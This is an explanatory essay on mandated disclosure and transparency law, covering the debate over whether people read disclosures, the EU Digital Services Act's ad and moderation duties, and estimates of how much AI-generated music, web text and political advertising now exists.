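# Disclosure and transparency rules under machine-scale content generation

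## How disclosure rules are supposed to work

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to give someone information. Lawmakers use it instead of regulating what people and companies may do. Lenders must state the interest rate on a loan, doctors must describe the alternatives to an operation, and online platforms must show who paid for an ad. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) found several hundred such duties in the statutes of three US states, covering businesses from mortgage lenders to dog breeders. Newer disclosure laws cover online content, and generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio and video on request) now lets anyone make far more of it. When each ad or post must carry a disclosure, readers get far more disclosures but have no more time to read them.

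Lawmakers can also forbid or require conduct directly. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that sets transparency and risk duties for online platforms, combines disclosure with a direct ban in Article 26. In the final text from the Council of the EU, the article requires platforms to let each viewer of an ad see that it is an ad, on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it, and the main criteria used to select that viewer. It also bans platforms from targeting ads by profiling people on sensitive data such as their health or religion. Users get the full benefit of the ban even if they never open an ad's explanation, but the explanation helps only if someone reads and acts on it, or if the advertiser expects someone to.

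### Why lawmakers choose disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider note that disclosure needs almost no public spending, because the cost falls on the party that was holding the information back. The DSA goes further than most laws by charging the largest platforms an annual supervisory fee, part of which pays for running a public database to which they must send their own disclosures. The cost to companies can still be large, as Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) point out in *Targeting Transparency*, because they have to collect the information before they can publish it.

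Disclosure rules also leave people free to choose. A lender who must state the interest rate may still charge any rate the law otherwise allows, and a borrower may still accept it. The rules do not restrict prices, quality or entry to the market. That makes disclosure acceptable to people who distrust regulation, and it fits the belief that adults decide best for themselves once they know the facts.

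Such laws therefore pass easily. The US Senate approved the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, the model for most later consumer credit law, 92 to 0. Companies seldom fight hard against a disclosure duty, because the likely alternative is a stricter rule. Even The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, a reply to a later book by Ben-Shahar and Schneider, grants that policymakers often adopt disclosure as a political compromise without examining more effective measures. In the same debate, The Regulatory Review's *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease* (2015) goes further, arguing that the underlying fault is a failure to regulate markets and that disclosure gives firms cover for that failure.

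Another reason is that when a disclosure law disappoints, lawmakers can always conclude that the notice lacked some fact or needed a better format, and order more disclosure. American mortgage contracts already carried a long list of required disclosures before the subprime crisis. Congress responded in 2008 with measures that included one more, a revised statement of the loan's full annual cost, due three days before signing. Ben-Shahar and Schneider observe that disclosure duties tend to grow and rarely shrink, so the volume of disclosure was rising well before software could write ads.

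Weil and colleagues list three cases where disclosure is the wrong tool: experts have no agreed way to measure what would be disclosed, nobody can explain the risk clearly, or the responsible agency lacks the capacity to oversee the system. They add that a ban is better when people's varied responses to a warning would leave an unacceptable danger in place, as with mercury in food.

### The action cycle

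The most widely used account of how disclosure succeeds is the action cycle, developed by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who ran a research project on transparency policy at Harvard. People who receive new information must notice it, understand it, and change a choice because of it, such as what they buy, where they invest or how they vote. The organization that disclosed the information must then notice the changed choices and change its products or conduct in the way lawmakers intended. The policy fails if people ignore the information, or if the organization misreads their reaction or finds a cheaper way to look good.

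The standard example of a disclosure rule is the hygiene grade that restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display since 1997. Inspectors score each kitchen on a 100-point checklist, and the restaurant posts the resulting A, B or C in its front window. In *From Food to Finance*, Fung, Graham and colleagues (2005) explain that the design is strong because customers care about the information, cannot get it otherwise, can compare it at a glance, and see it while deciding where to eat. Managers know this and clean up. The brief reports better hygiene and a significant drop in hospital admissions for food-related illness, though later researchers disputed the drop in illness.

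Most disclosures lack some of those advantages. The 2005 brief examined 15 American systems and judged some highly effective, some moderately effective and others ineffective. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) extended the work to 18 American and international policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people meant to use it. People sometimes use the information for a different purpose than lawmakers intended. Lawmakers introduced nutrition labels to reduce heart disease and cancer, but many shoppers wanted to lose weight, so they counted calories and paid less attention to saturated fat. Organizations can also respond in unintended ways. Hospitals that must publish only some safety measures may let the unpublished risks grow, or turn away high-risk patients who would worsen their figures.

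Weil and colleagues cite research that complicates the cycle. It found that American chemical companies began to cut their toxic emissions once they had to publish them, before the press or the public had reacted. Studies of drinking-water suppliers found something similar. So a disclosure can change a company's conduct without being read, provided the company believes that someone may read it. This is probably the best argument for keeping disclosures that hardly anyone opens. The effect has a limit, though, because a company that publishes one report among fifty has more to fear from a reader than an advertiser with one entry among fifty million.

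### The disclosure chain

A hygiene grade in a window needs no archive, because every passer-by sees the same notice. But an online ad disappears after the viewer scrolls past, and two neighbors may never see the same one, so readers need a record and a place to find it. Disclosure about online content therefore depends on a chain of five steps, the disclosure chain: legal duty, record, storage and search, reading, and action.

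Suppose a city in the EU is about to vote on a new airport runway. A residents' group runs an ad against the runway, a rival airport pays for the ad, and a large platform shows it to homeowners over fifty. A large platform that still carried political ads in the EU would be an exception. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) announced that the company would stop carrying such ads there in October 2025, citing the EU's new rules on political advertising, and Google also withdrew.

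The EU's new rules on political ads have applied since October 10, 2025. Open Terms Archive's *Political Advertising After the TTPA* describes how they replace disclosure at the platforms' discretion with a legal requirement. Digital Watch's *Meta to pull all political ads in EU ahead of new transparency law* lists what the platform must reveal: that the ad is political, who sponsors it, which election or issue it concerns, how much the sponsor paid, and how the ad was targeted. Someone must recognize the ad as political before any of this can happen. If the residents' group submits its ad as a plain appeal for peace and quiet, and neither the platform's staff nor its software detects the link to the referendum, the extra duty never takes effect. Article 26 of the DSA would still apply, since it covers ads of every kind.

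Next the platform makes the record, and each field in it can be wrong. The rival airport may have paid through a consultancy with an uninformative name. The targeting field can mislead because the sponsor chooses an audience, but the platform's software decides who within it sees the ad. The European Union's political advertising regulation acknowledges that these delivery algorithms are opaque and that their effect can differ from what the sponsor intended. Even an accurate record of the sponsor's instructions may therefore poorly describe the people who saw the ad.

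The record must then be stored where people can find it. Article 39 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to keep a public ad repository, commonly called an ad library. It must allow searches by several criteria at once and give software access through a programming interface. Platforms must keep most entries until one year after the ad last ran, but the political advertising regulation extends this to seven years for political ads. A historian studying the runway vote three years later should therefore still find the ad, unless nobody recognized it as political. But AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025) reports that Google deleted seven years of European political ad history around the time of its withdrawal. Existing ad libraries also have many smaller faults.

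Then someone has to read the disclosure. A homeowner might tap the label and see the rival airport's name, or a local reporter might search the library for "runway" and find that one company paid for ads by four residents' groups.

The last step is action, in which the homeowner trusts the ad less, the reporter publishes a story, or an authority opens a case. The European Commission's *Digital Services Act* summary gives a maximum fine of 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for breaches of the DSA. The rival airport may also stop paying for such ads, which would complete the action cycle.

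If each of the five steps worked four times in five, independently of the others, only about a third of disclosures would lead to any action (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). Ben-Shahar and Schneider base their general case against mandated disclosure on this kind of fragility, saying that it requires "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements". How strong their objection is depends a good deal on who is supposed to read the disclosures.

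### Three audiences

Individual users read disclosures for their own benefit, usually in a few seconds and while doing something else. What one homeowner learns about the runway ad protects only that homeowner, so a disclosure aimed at users has little effect unless a great many of them read and understand it. Someone who scrolls past 200 posts in an evening will still scroll past about 200 when there are a hundred times as many to choose from. But the growth in content can change how many of those 200 carry a notice, how often the notices are correct, and whether users still learn anything from a notice that appears everywhere.

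Expert intermediaries, such as researchers, journalists, campaign groups and commercial or political rivals, read disclosures on behalf of others. The American Prospect's review of *Full Disclosure* distinguishes consumers, who use disclosed information to choose, from citizen groups and the press, who use it to publicize failures. Financial reporting works largely through intermediaries. Few small investors study a company's accounts, but brokers, analysts and fund managers do. Share prices move quickly in response, and companies watch their share prices closely. One good reader can be enough here, which weakens the objection based on the arithmetic of the chain. But intermediaries choose what to look for, and Weil and colleagues warn that their agendas may differ from those of the people they claim to represent.

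A larger volume of ads makes the experts' work harder, because they work on the whole archive. If a campaign produces 10,000 ads and a newsroom has time to read 500 before the vote, it reads 5% of them. If the campaign produces a million, the same staff reads 0.05%. Search tools can help if the archive is complete and the reporter knows what to search for. In *Trading nuance for scale*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) argue that outsiders need what scholars call observability, the capacity to watch a platform's behavior continuously. They argue that publication alone gives outsiders only a selection that the platform has curated.

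The regulator has powers the others lack. Under the DSA, authorities can demand unpublished data from a platform, require it to explain how its algorithms work, and punish it. Agencies can also use disclosed data in decisions they already have to make. American banks have had to report their mortgage lending since 1975, now broken down by race, gender, income and neighborhood, and regulators may weigh those figures when a bank asks permission to merge. A regulator has few staff and can bring only a few cases a year, however many violations occur. But it can often work with a rate, such as the share of political ads that name a false sponsor, which can be estimated without reading every ad.

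### The duties in the Digital Services Act

The DSA has disclosures for all three audiences, which makes it the most useful single law for studying the effects of volume. The articles that matter most here are these:

| Article | What the company must do | Main audience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | Give the affected user a statement of reasons for each decision to restrict content, payments or an account | User |
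| 24(5) | Send those statements, without personal data, to the European Commission's public DSA Transparency Database | Experts and regulators |
| 26 | Mark each ad as it appears and explain who is behind it and why this person sees it | User |
| 34 | Assess at least once a year the systemic risks that its service creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections | Regulators |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year | Regulators |
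| 39 | Keep a public, searchable repository of the ads it has shown | Experts |
| 40 | Give regulators and qualified researchers access to data | Experts and regulators |

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers every hosting service. Articles 24(5) and 26 cover online platforms other than small firms, and the other listed rules apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission has run the database since September 25, 2023, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Experts can also read the risk assessments and audits, because companies must publish versions of both. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) noted that a Commission review of EU digital law, open for comment until March 2026, could lead to reform of the DSA.

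Article 17 makes an exception for volume by not requiring a statement of reasons when a platform removes "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which in practice means spam. Article 39 has no such exception for its ad repository, so each advertisement needs its own entry even if it is nearly identical to others. Articles 34 and 37 apply to the service as a whole, so the number of reports they require stays the same regardless of how much users post.

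The effect of generative AI on these laws therefore depends on the step and the reader. If content grows a hundredfold and human attention does not, which steps fail, for which readers, and can they be repaired?

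## Why people rarely use the disclosures they receive

People ignored most disclosures long before software could write ads. Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who teach law at Chicago and Michigan, used that fact to make the best-known case against mandated disclosure, first in a 2010 paper and then in a book. They want lawmakers to abandon it. Several of the problems they describe would exist even if a borrower had only one loan contract to read, but another gets worse with each added notice.

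### The tasks a disclosure depends on

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that lawmakers, companies and readers must each complete several tasks, and that disclosure fails if any one of those tasks fails. Lawmakers have to find a real problem, judge that disclosure suits it, choose the facts people need, and describe those facts precisely enough for companies to comply. Ben-Shahar and Schneider expect lawmakers to demand too much, because they can always imagine someone whom one more fact would have helped. Asking the public does not restrain lawmakers. In a survey the two cite, 76% of patients wanted to hear about any adverse effect of a treatment, however rare. Yet when a Minnesota institute gave consumers a 16-page report card comparing 38 health plans on 20 measures, they found it cumbersome.

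The company then has to interpret the duty, gather the facts and present them. The Federal Reserve wrote detailed rules to explain the Truth in Lending Act, and one legal scholar concluded that the Fed's own pamphlets for lenders broke those rules. Even a simple message can be worded in many ways. Before questioning suspects, American police must tell them their rights in a Miranda warning. Researchers collected 945 different versions of the warning from 638 jurisdictions, ranging from 21 to 408 words. Some companies also comply in a way that defeats the purpose. When American health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might distort treatment. More often, they described the payments as rewards for better care.

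To use a disclosure, readers have to find the information, understand it, remember it until they decide, and work out what it means for them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite studies showing that many people fail at these steps. In one, 90% of consumers did not understand how the annual percentage rate on a loan relates to simple interest. In another, only 22% of 200 patients could use a label to work out the net carbohydrates in two slices of bread. In *TMI?*, a review of their book, Bubb argues that the problem starts even earlier, because disclosure assumes that people want to make all their important decisions carefully, and most people would rather not.

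Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, agrees with roughly 85% of this but rejects the conclusion that a disclosure law has failed if people do some of the necessary tasks poorly. Craswell, a law professor who once worked at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), counts nine tasks in the argument and points out that each can succeed by degrees. If 22% of readers can use a bread label, it may have helped that 22%. Whether that counts as success depends on what the label cost and how serious the prevented mistakes were. Craswell found no study among those the two cite that added up a disclosure's costs and benefits and reported a net loss.

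Craswell seems right about this. The five-step chain with an 80% chance at each step led to action about a third of the time, which would be an excellent result for a warning about a fatal side effect. Some people also defend disclosure for reasons that don't depend on how many people read it. *Disclosure as Distribution* points out that anyone who thinks a doctor owes patients the facts as a matter of respect will not call an unread form a failure. That defense suits a patient's consent form better than a database of ads, which is useful only if somebody searches it.

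### Overload and accumulation

Ben-Shahar and Schneider distinguish two problems of quantity. One is overload, which occurs when a single disclosure holds more than its reader can take in. Psychologists have long estimated that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and a disclosure can quickly exceed that limit. The average Miranda warning has 96 words, but a researcher who studied the warnings estimated that people can process fewer than 75. The researcher also found that suspects who had not finished high school recalled only 56% of the material, even with prompts.

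Accumulation occurs when people receive more disclosures than anyone could read, even if each one may be short and clear. Lawmakers hardly notice the problem because they write one disclosure duty at a time, and nobody votes against a new loan notice on the grounds that people already get too many notices about food and medicine. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) compares attention to a common pasture where every lawmaker grazes a few more sheep. The book imagines someone who reads every disclosure, pausing the television to read the fine print in a commercial and studying the toaster's warning label before breakfast.

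The usual remedy for unread disclosures is a shorter, clearer form, but this addresses only the overload from each form. After the 2008 financial crisis, the newly created US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau redesigned the main mortgage disclosure and tested drafts on volunteers until the form scored well. Ben-Shahar calls the result admirable. But it is only one of at least 50 forms a borrower receives when signing a mortgage, which together can easily exceed a hundred pages. Other statutes require the rest, and no single agency can reduce the number of forms.

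Simpler wording can also cause misunderstandings. EU guidelines let drug leaflets describe a side effect as "common" if it affects between 1% and 10% of users. Patients took the word to mean about 45%, and doctors about 25%.

### How much people read

In the late 1990s, the FTC decided against a general privacy law for the internet, hoping that websites would publish privacy policies voluntarily and that users would compare them. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated how many hours a year reading these policies would add up to. They counted the words in the policies of 75 popular websites, divided by a typical reading speed of 250 words a minute, and multiplied by the number of different sites an American visits in a year.

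| Estimate | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words per policy | 2,071 | 2,514 | 3,112 |
| Minutes per policy | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Different sites per year | 1,354 | 1,462 | 1,518 |
| Hours per year | 181 | 244 | 304 |

The paper's central estimate is that reading 1,462 policies a year at 10 minutes each would take 244 hours. (Its conclusion gives 201 hours, which does not follow from its own inputs.) That is 40 minutes every day, more than half the time the average person then spent online. Skimming would still take about 154 hours a year, based on an online experiment in which 212 participants needed about six minutes to find the company's street address in a policy.

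The least certain input is the number of sites. The ratings firm Nielsen counted the different sites people visited in a week and in a month, but not in a year. McDonald and Cranor calculated how much the sites visited in one week overlapped with those visited the next, and assumed that months overlap to the same degree. People probably return to familiar sites more over a year than that assumption allows, so the estimate of 1,462 sites is probably too high. Half as many sites would still mean 122 hours, or three working weeks.

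*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) examined what people actually do with license agreements, using browsing records from January 2007. The records came from a panel of American households that had agreed to let a research company log every page they opened. The sample covered 45,091 households that visited the websites of 66 software companies, all of which let shoppers open the license agreement before buying but did not require them to.

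Shoppers made 120,545 visits to the software retailers in which they looked at two or more pages. They opened a license in 55 of those visits, or about one in 2,200. Of the 5,509 visits that reached the checkout, five included opening a license. Shoppers who opened a license spent a median of 29 seconds on it, long enough to read about 120 words at 250 words a minute. The average license had 2,277 words. In the version published in 2014, Bakos and colleagues followed 48,154 monthly visitors to 90 companies and found that one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the license.

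Economists have answered concerns about low reading rates with the idea of an informed minority. If enough buyers read the terms, and sellers cannot tell who they are, sellers must offer good terms to everyone or lose the readers' business. In one worked example from the economists who developed the idea, a third of buyers is enough. But when Bakos and colleagues estimated what it would cost a software company to add one term that favors buyers, maintenance and support, they concluded that the company would do better to lose every buyer who reads the terms than to add this one. That would probably remain true even with a hundred times as many readers.

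Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, used similar browsing data to test whether shoppers skipped the licenses because they were too hard to find. Displaying the license more prominently made almost no difference to how many shoppers read it, and those who did read it were as likely to buy when the terms were harsh as when they were mild.

None of these documents is a typical mandated disclosure. Companies write licenses mainly to protect themselves, and most American websites did not have to publish a privacy policy. Eric Orts, defending disclosure in The Regulatory Review, objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider treat private fine print as if the government had ordered it. The objection is fair, but it defends only some disclosures. People who will not spend ten minutes reading a license have no obvious reason to spend that long on a consent form just because a statute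 requires the form. The click data are much weaker evidence of how people treat a letter grade in a restaurant window, which takes a second to read.

### When a notice misleads

Readers who do notice a disclosure can come away worse informed. Craswell describes an experiment by the marketing researcher Cornelia Pechmann. UPS had advertised, truthfully, that it charged three dollars less than Federal Express for delivery by 10:30 the next morning. UPS charged more than Federal Express for delivery by 5 p.m., but 37% of the people who saw the ad believed it was cheaper for that too. When Pechmann added small print saying that the comparison covered only packages delivered by 10:30, the share with this false belief fell to 29%. But the share who correctly understood that UPS was cheaper for 10:30 delivery also fell, from 47% to 33%.

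Notices about conflicts of interest can also have the opposite of their intended effect. Medical researchers who stand to profit from a study sometimes have to tell volunteers, so that the volunteers will be wary. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite interviews in which some people took the financial interest as a good sign, reasoning that a researcher with money at stake would want the study done well.

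Bubb concludes from such results that researchers should test disclosures one at a time and that lawmakers should keep those that work. Bubb also thinks the book's critique misses a class of disclosures. Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize disclosures that try to improve careful decisions, but others only aim to push a quick, intuitive reaction in a particular direction, and readers don't need to study them.

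Testing disclosures is better than presuming in general that they work or don't, but the usual tests miss the effect of accumulation. Volunteers in a laboratory usually see one notice and have time to read it, and the new mortgage form did well under those conditions. To measure the effect of accumulation, researchers would have to show a notice among the dozens that people see on an ordinary day and check whether it drew attention away from the others.

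### Changing what companies do

Craswell's main contribution is to separate two effects of disclosure laws. The static effect helps people choose better among products already on sale, while the dynamic effect gives sellers a reason to improve what they sell. Let *s* be a product's true safety and *r* a buyer's estimate of it. A static disclosure succeeds if it moves *r* closer to *s*. A dynamic disclosure succeeds if it moves ∂*r*/∂*s*, the change in the buyer's estimate per unit change in true safety, closer to 1. If a carmaker improves safety by ten points and buyers' estimates rise by only three, ∂*r*/∂*s* is 0.3, and the carmaker gets too little credit to make the improvement worthwhile.

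A disclosure can have a dynamic effect even on a poorly informed public. Few drivers know how the US government measures fuel economy, but they can see that one car's number is higher than another's. The two effects can conflict. Craswell imagines a law that requires the same salt warning on every packet of food. Shoppers might learn that salt is dangerous but pay less attention to which brands contain more of it.

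Craswell's examples suggest that disclosure can have a dynamic effect. In 1990 Congress required nutrition labels on packaged food, and the rule took effect in 1994. Until then, makers of low-fat salad dressing had advertised their fat content voluntarily, while makers of fatty dressing did not have to disclose it. The economist Alan Mathios found that fatty dressings were already slowly losing market share and began losing it much faster in 1994. Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that most shoppers find the labels confusing. Craswell considers this beside the point because it concerns only the static effect. But the sales figures do not isolate a dynamic effect, since shoppers may have been choosing differently among the same dressings.

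Cigarettes provide better evidence that disclosure can change products. Between 1950 and 1963, American smokers could find each brand's tar and nicotine content in magazines or cigarette companies' ads in some years but not in others. Average tar and nicotine levels generally fell while the figures were available and stopped falling when they disappeared. Public concern about smoking grew throughout the period, so it cannot easily explain why the decline stopped and restarted. However, most of these disclosures were voluntary, so the episode is weaker evidence that legally required disclosure can change products.

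Cigarette companies could compete over tar figures because the figures differed from brand to brand. The later health warning was identical on every packet, and no company used it to promote its cigarettes. A standard notice that an ad was made with AI also gives companies nothing to compete over, however readers respond to it.

### Restaurant grades and the trouble with them

The hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows have nearly everything Craswell asks for. They are simple and differ between competitors. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated that the grades cut local hospital admissions for food-borne illness by as much as 20%. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept the program as a success.

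Daniel Ho, a law professor, later studied restaurant grades in New York, San Diego and several other cities and found practically no benefit. In San Diego 99% of restaurants had an A, so customers learned almost nothing from the grade. New York had deeper problems. Inspectors had wide discretion in scoring, and the scoring sheet emphasized faults other than the ones health experts consider most serious. A kitchen that was clean on the day of the inspection could be dangerous a few days later. A restaurant with a poor grade could also ask for a second inspection and display only the later result. As a result, inspectors spent much of their time revisiting B restaurants that hoped for an A, and little on C restaurants, which were presumably the dirtiest.

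Craswell leaves open whether restaurant grades worked in Los Angeles and failed elsewhere, or whether the data are too poor to tell. Hospital admissions for food poisoning include people who fell ill from their own cooking, and some researchers have had to count web searches for "food poisoning" instead. Either way, a simple format does not make the underlying information more accurate, and New Yorkers who trusted the letter in a restaurant's window were relying on an unreliable inspection.

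Craswell adds that the same inspectors' mistakes would undermine a stricter law. If New York closed every restaurant without an A, it would shut some clean kitchens and spare some dirty ones. Much of the case against disclosure applies equally to direct regulation, which also needs lawmakers to identify the right problem and describe it well. Craswell concedes that overload is different, because a direct rule gives consumers nothing to read. The same is true of accumulation. Jin, replying to the book in The Regulatory Review's *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015), agreed that documenting the pitfalls was useful but doubted that they justified dismissing disclosure everywhere.

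### Do intermediaries need a mandate?

In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review, Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that good intermediaries replace mandated disclosure and can do their work without it. They are responding to the suggestion that experts might read disclosures for ordinary people who will not.

Outsiders can sometimes test a product themselves. *Consumer Reports* and *Reader's Digest* were publishing tar and nicotine figures in the early 1950s, before the federal government began its own tests in 1967. Anyone could buy a packet of cigarettes and send it to a laboratory. Outsiders can also test toasters and, to some extent, restaurants.

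People are much more likely to use disclosures when the company holds the information. Stock analysts work largely from accounts that companies must by law publish and have audited. *Disclosure as Distribution* notes that Ben-Shahar and Schneider make an exception for securities markets, where some readers are sophisticated and disclosure can help the unsophisticated too.

Targeted ads are an extreme case. In the runway example, a thirty-year-old reporter who rents a flat will never see the ads that the platform shows only to homeowners over fifty. The reporter might learn what the ads look like by asking older readers for screenshots. But a screenshot does not reveal who paid if the ad hides it, and it cannot show how much they paid or who else saw the ad. Only the platform holds those facts. It can publish them voluntarily, but it can also withdraw them, as Google did with its European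 archive of political ads. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's claim fails for targeted ads because intermediaries need the mandate, as would any AI system that read disclosures on people's behalf.

A reading rate of one in a thousand is far too low for consumer contracts, but it could be enough for an ad library, because one good intermediary who opens the right entry can inform many people.

### What more content makes worse

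Most of the tasks on Ben-Shahar and Schneider's list do not depend on volume. A hundredfold increase in ads does not make it harder for lawmakers to decide which facts an ad should disclose. It also does not lengthen the disclosure for any single ad, so overload stays the same. Accumulation, however, grows in proportion to the number of disclosures. McDonald and Cranor calculated their total by multiplying the number of policies by the minutes each one takes. With a hundred times as many policies, a reader could stay at 244 hours only if the average policy shrank from 2,514 words to 25. A five-word label is already about as short as possible, so the only way to reduce the time such labels take is to have fewer of them.

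That growth mainly affects the researchers and regulators who work on whole archives. It also makes companies less afraid that someone will read their disclosures, and so less likely to behave well. In a large enough ad library, a dishonest sponsor can reasonably ignore the risk of being read unless readers have some way to find the entries worth opening.

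## How much content generative systems add

People who say that AI is flooding the internet can mean how many items AI systems generate, how many of those people publish, how many platforms show to somebody, or how many get attention. These numbers can differ enormously for a single campaign, and different disclosure duties apply to different numbers.

Suppose the rival airport in the runway vote uses an AI tool to make its ads. The tool generates 2,000 versions and the campaign uploads 600. The platform shows 400 of them to at least one person, and together they appear 900,000 times in people's feeds. In 50,000 of those cases, the person looks at the ad for more than a second.

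| Quantity | In the example | Duty that applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated | 2,000 versions | A machine-readable mark (a watermark or metadata by which software can tell that content is AI-made), where the law requires one |
| Published | 600 uploads | A statement of reasons for each upload that the platform restricts (Articles 17 and 24(5) of the DSA) |
| Shown | 400 ads, 900,000 appearances | One repository entry for each of the 400 ads (Article 39), and a notice at each of the 900,000 appearances (Article 26) |
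| Given attention | 50,000 looks | None |

Articles 26 and 39 both concern ads that people are shown, but the number of different ads affects only the repository required by Article 39. If the airport had spent the same money on a single ad, viewers would still have received about 900,000 notices under Article 26, but the repository would have gained one entry instead of 400.

### Music uploads

Deezer, a French streaming service, publishes unusually complete figures because it runs an AI detector on incoming tracks and knows what its listeners play. Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer* reports that fully AI-generated tracks rose from 10,000 a day in January 2025 to over 30,000 that September. Music Business Worldwide's *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily* (2026) extends the series to January 2026, and Wendel's Deezer announcement, *AI music toggle lets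 users filter content* (2026), gives nearly 90,000 for October. Deezer also states what share of deliveries these tracks make up, so one can estimate how many other tracks arrived each day.

| Month | AI tracks a day | Share of deliveries | Other tracks a day (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
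| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| October 2026 | 90,000 | about 50% | 90,000 |

The October share is approximate, since Deezer says only that AI tracks exceed half of deliveries on peak days. Still, the last column barely changes, so AI music seems to have added to other music rather than replaced it. AI deliveries grew ninefold, but total deliveries less than doubled, from about 100,000 a day to about 180,000. A law requiring Deezer to label AI tracks would therefore cover nine times as many tracks as before, while one requiring a record for every track would cover less than twice as many.

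These figures depend on the detector. RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) reports Deezer's claim to filter 99.9% of AI music. This percentage is the claimed recall, the share of AI tracks that the detector catches. Deezer can measure recall only on tracks whose origin it knows, and its detector might miss more tracks from a new music generator. If true recall were 80%, the 90,000 detected tracks would imply 112,500 AI tracks a day, or about 62% of deliveries. Wrongly flagged human tracks mattered more at the start. Flagging 1% of 90,000 human tracks by mistake adds 900 to the count, which is 9% of the January 2025 figure but 1% of the latest one.

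Deezer's running totals are also a reason for some caution. Deezer had tagged 13.4 million AI tracks by January 2026 and reported detecting 42 million by August, a rise of well over 100,000 a day. The detector may also have found older tracks in the catalog, or the two totals may count different things.

Listeners play very little of this music. AI tracks made up about 0.5% of streams on Deezer in September 2025 and between 1% and 3% a year later. Deezer found that up to 85% of AI-track streams in 2025 were fraudulent, usually because someone used software to play the tracks and collect royalties. If that rate also applied a year later, real listening to AI music would be between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams. However, Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which partly explains the low figure.

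Customers of other streaming services have come across more AI-generated music than they realize. Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026) reports that nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, while 74% of streaming users surveyed thought they had none. These tracks could still account for very little listening. If everyone had 500 saved tracks and each track had a 0.17% chance of being AI-generated, 57% of people would have at least one.

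### Web pages

The best estimate for text comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web, dated January 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of main text in the latest snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited. The length requirement excludes pages such as login screens. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

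No detector of AI text is reliable enough to give such an estimate directly. Let *p* be the true share of AI pages, *s* the detector's recall, and *f* the share of human pages that it wrongly flags. The share of pages flagged, *q*, is then

*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

If 2% of pages are AI-made, a detector with 90% recall that wrongly flags 5% of human pages will flag 6.7% of all pages, more than three times the true share. If 24% are AI-made, it will flag 25.4%, because the AI pages it misses largely offset the human pages it wrongly flags. Low estimates are therefore the least trustworthy. *Machines in the Crowd* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that about 2.5% of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 were AI-generated. If that is the raw share a detector flagged, a false-positive rate of 2.5% would produce it even if none of the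 posts were AI-generated.

Poor recall, by contrast, makes estimates too low. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of AI text in languages other than English. They estimate that 17% of non-English pages contain AI text, but that detector would have flagged less than 3% of those pages, not counting false alarms. They did not use it for non-English pages.

To correct for such errors, they combined two detectors with test sets of known origin. They also ran the detectors on snapshots from before 2022, when almost no page could contain AI text, so nearly every flag was a mistake. The correction might still be off if people have since begun to write more like chatbots, though the model allows error rates to change after that period. The resulting range of 22.9% to 24.4% accounts for uncertainty about the detectors, but not for Common Crawl's incomplete coverage of the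 web.

The estimate counts published pages, and people probably see AI text on fewer than one in four of the pages they visit. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages from the few hundred most heavily linked domains, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, compared with 27.5% from the least connected domains, which include many small businesses and personal sites. Someone who followed links at random would spend much more time on the heavily linked sites than their number of pages suggests. AI text appeared on 5.8% of government pages.

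Studies of new articles can show a different trend from studies of the whole web. Visokay and colleagues cite work by the marketing firm Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English articles rose sharply and then stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. Even when the AI share of new articles is level, the AI share of all articles online rises as new ones accumulate.

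If none of the AI pages replaced a page that someone would have written anyway, a 24% share would mean they made the web only about a third larger. The true addition is smaller, because the 24% includes human-written text that a chatbot polished.

### Ads in the 2026 midterms

Spending on AI-made political ads grew far faster, rising more than 3,000-fold from the 2024 US elections to the 2026 midterms, according to a short Nieman Lab item, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Deck credits the figure to Poynter, a journalism organization, and does not say who did the counting. The $187 million is probably a later total from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the project had found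 $137 million in spending by October 11, and less than $50,000 in all of 2024. Dividing $187 million by $50,000 gives about 3,700, which is consistent with the increase Deck reports.

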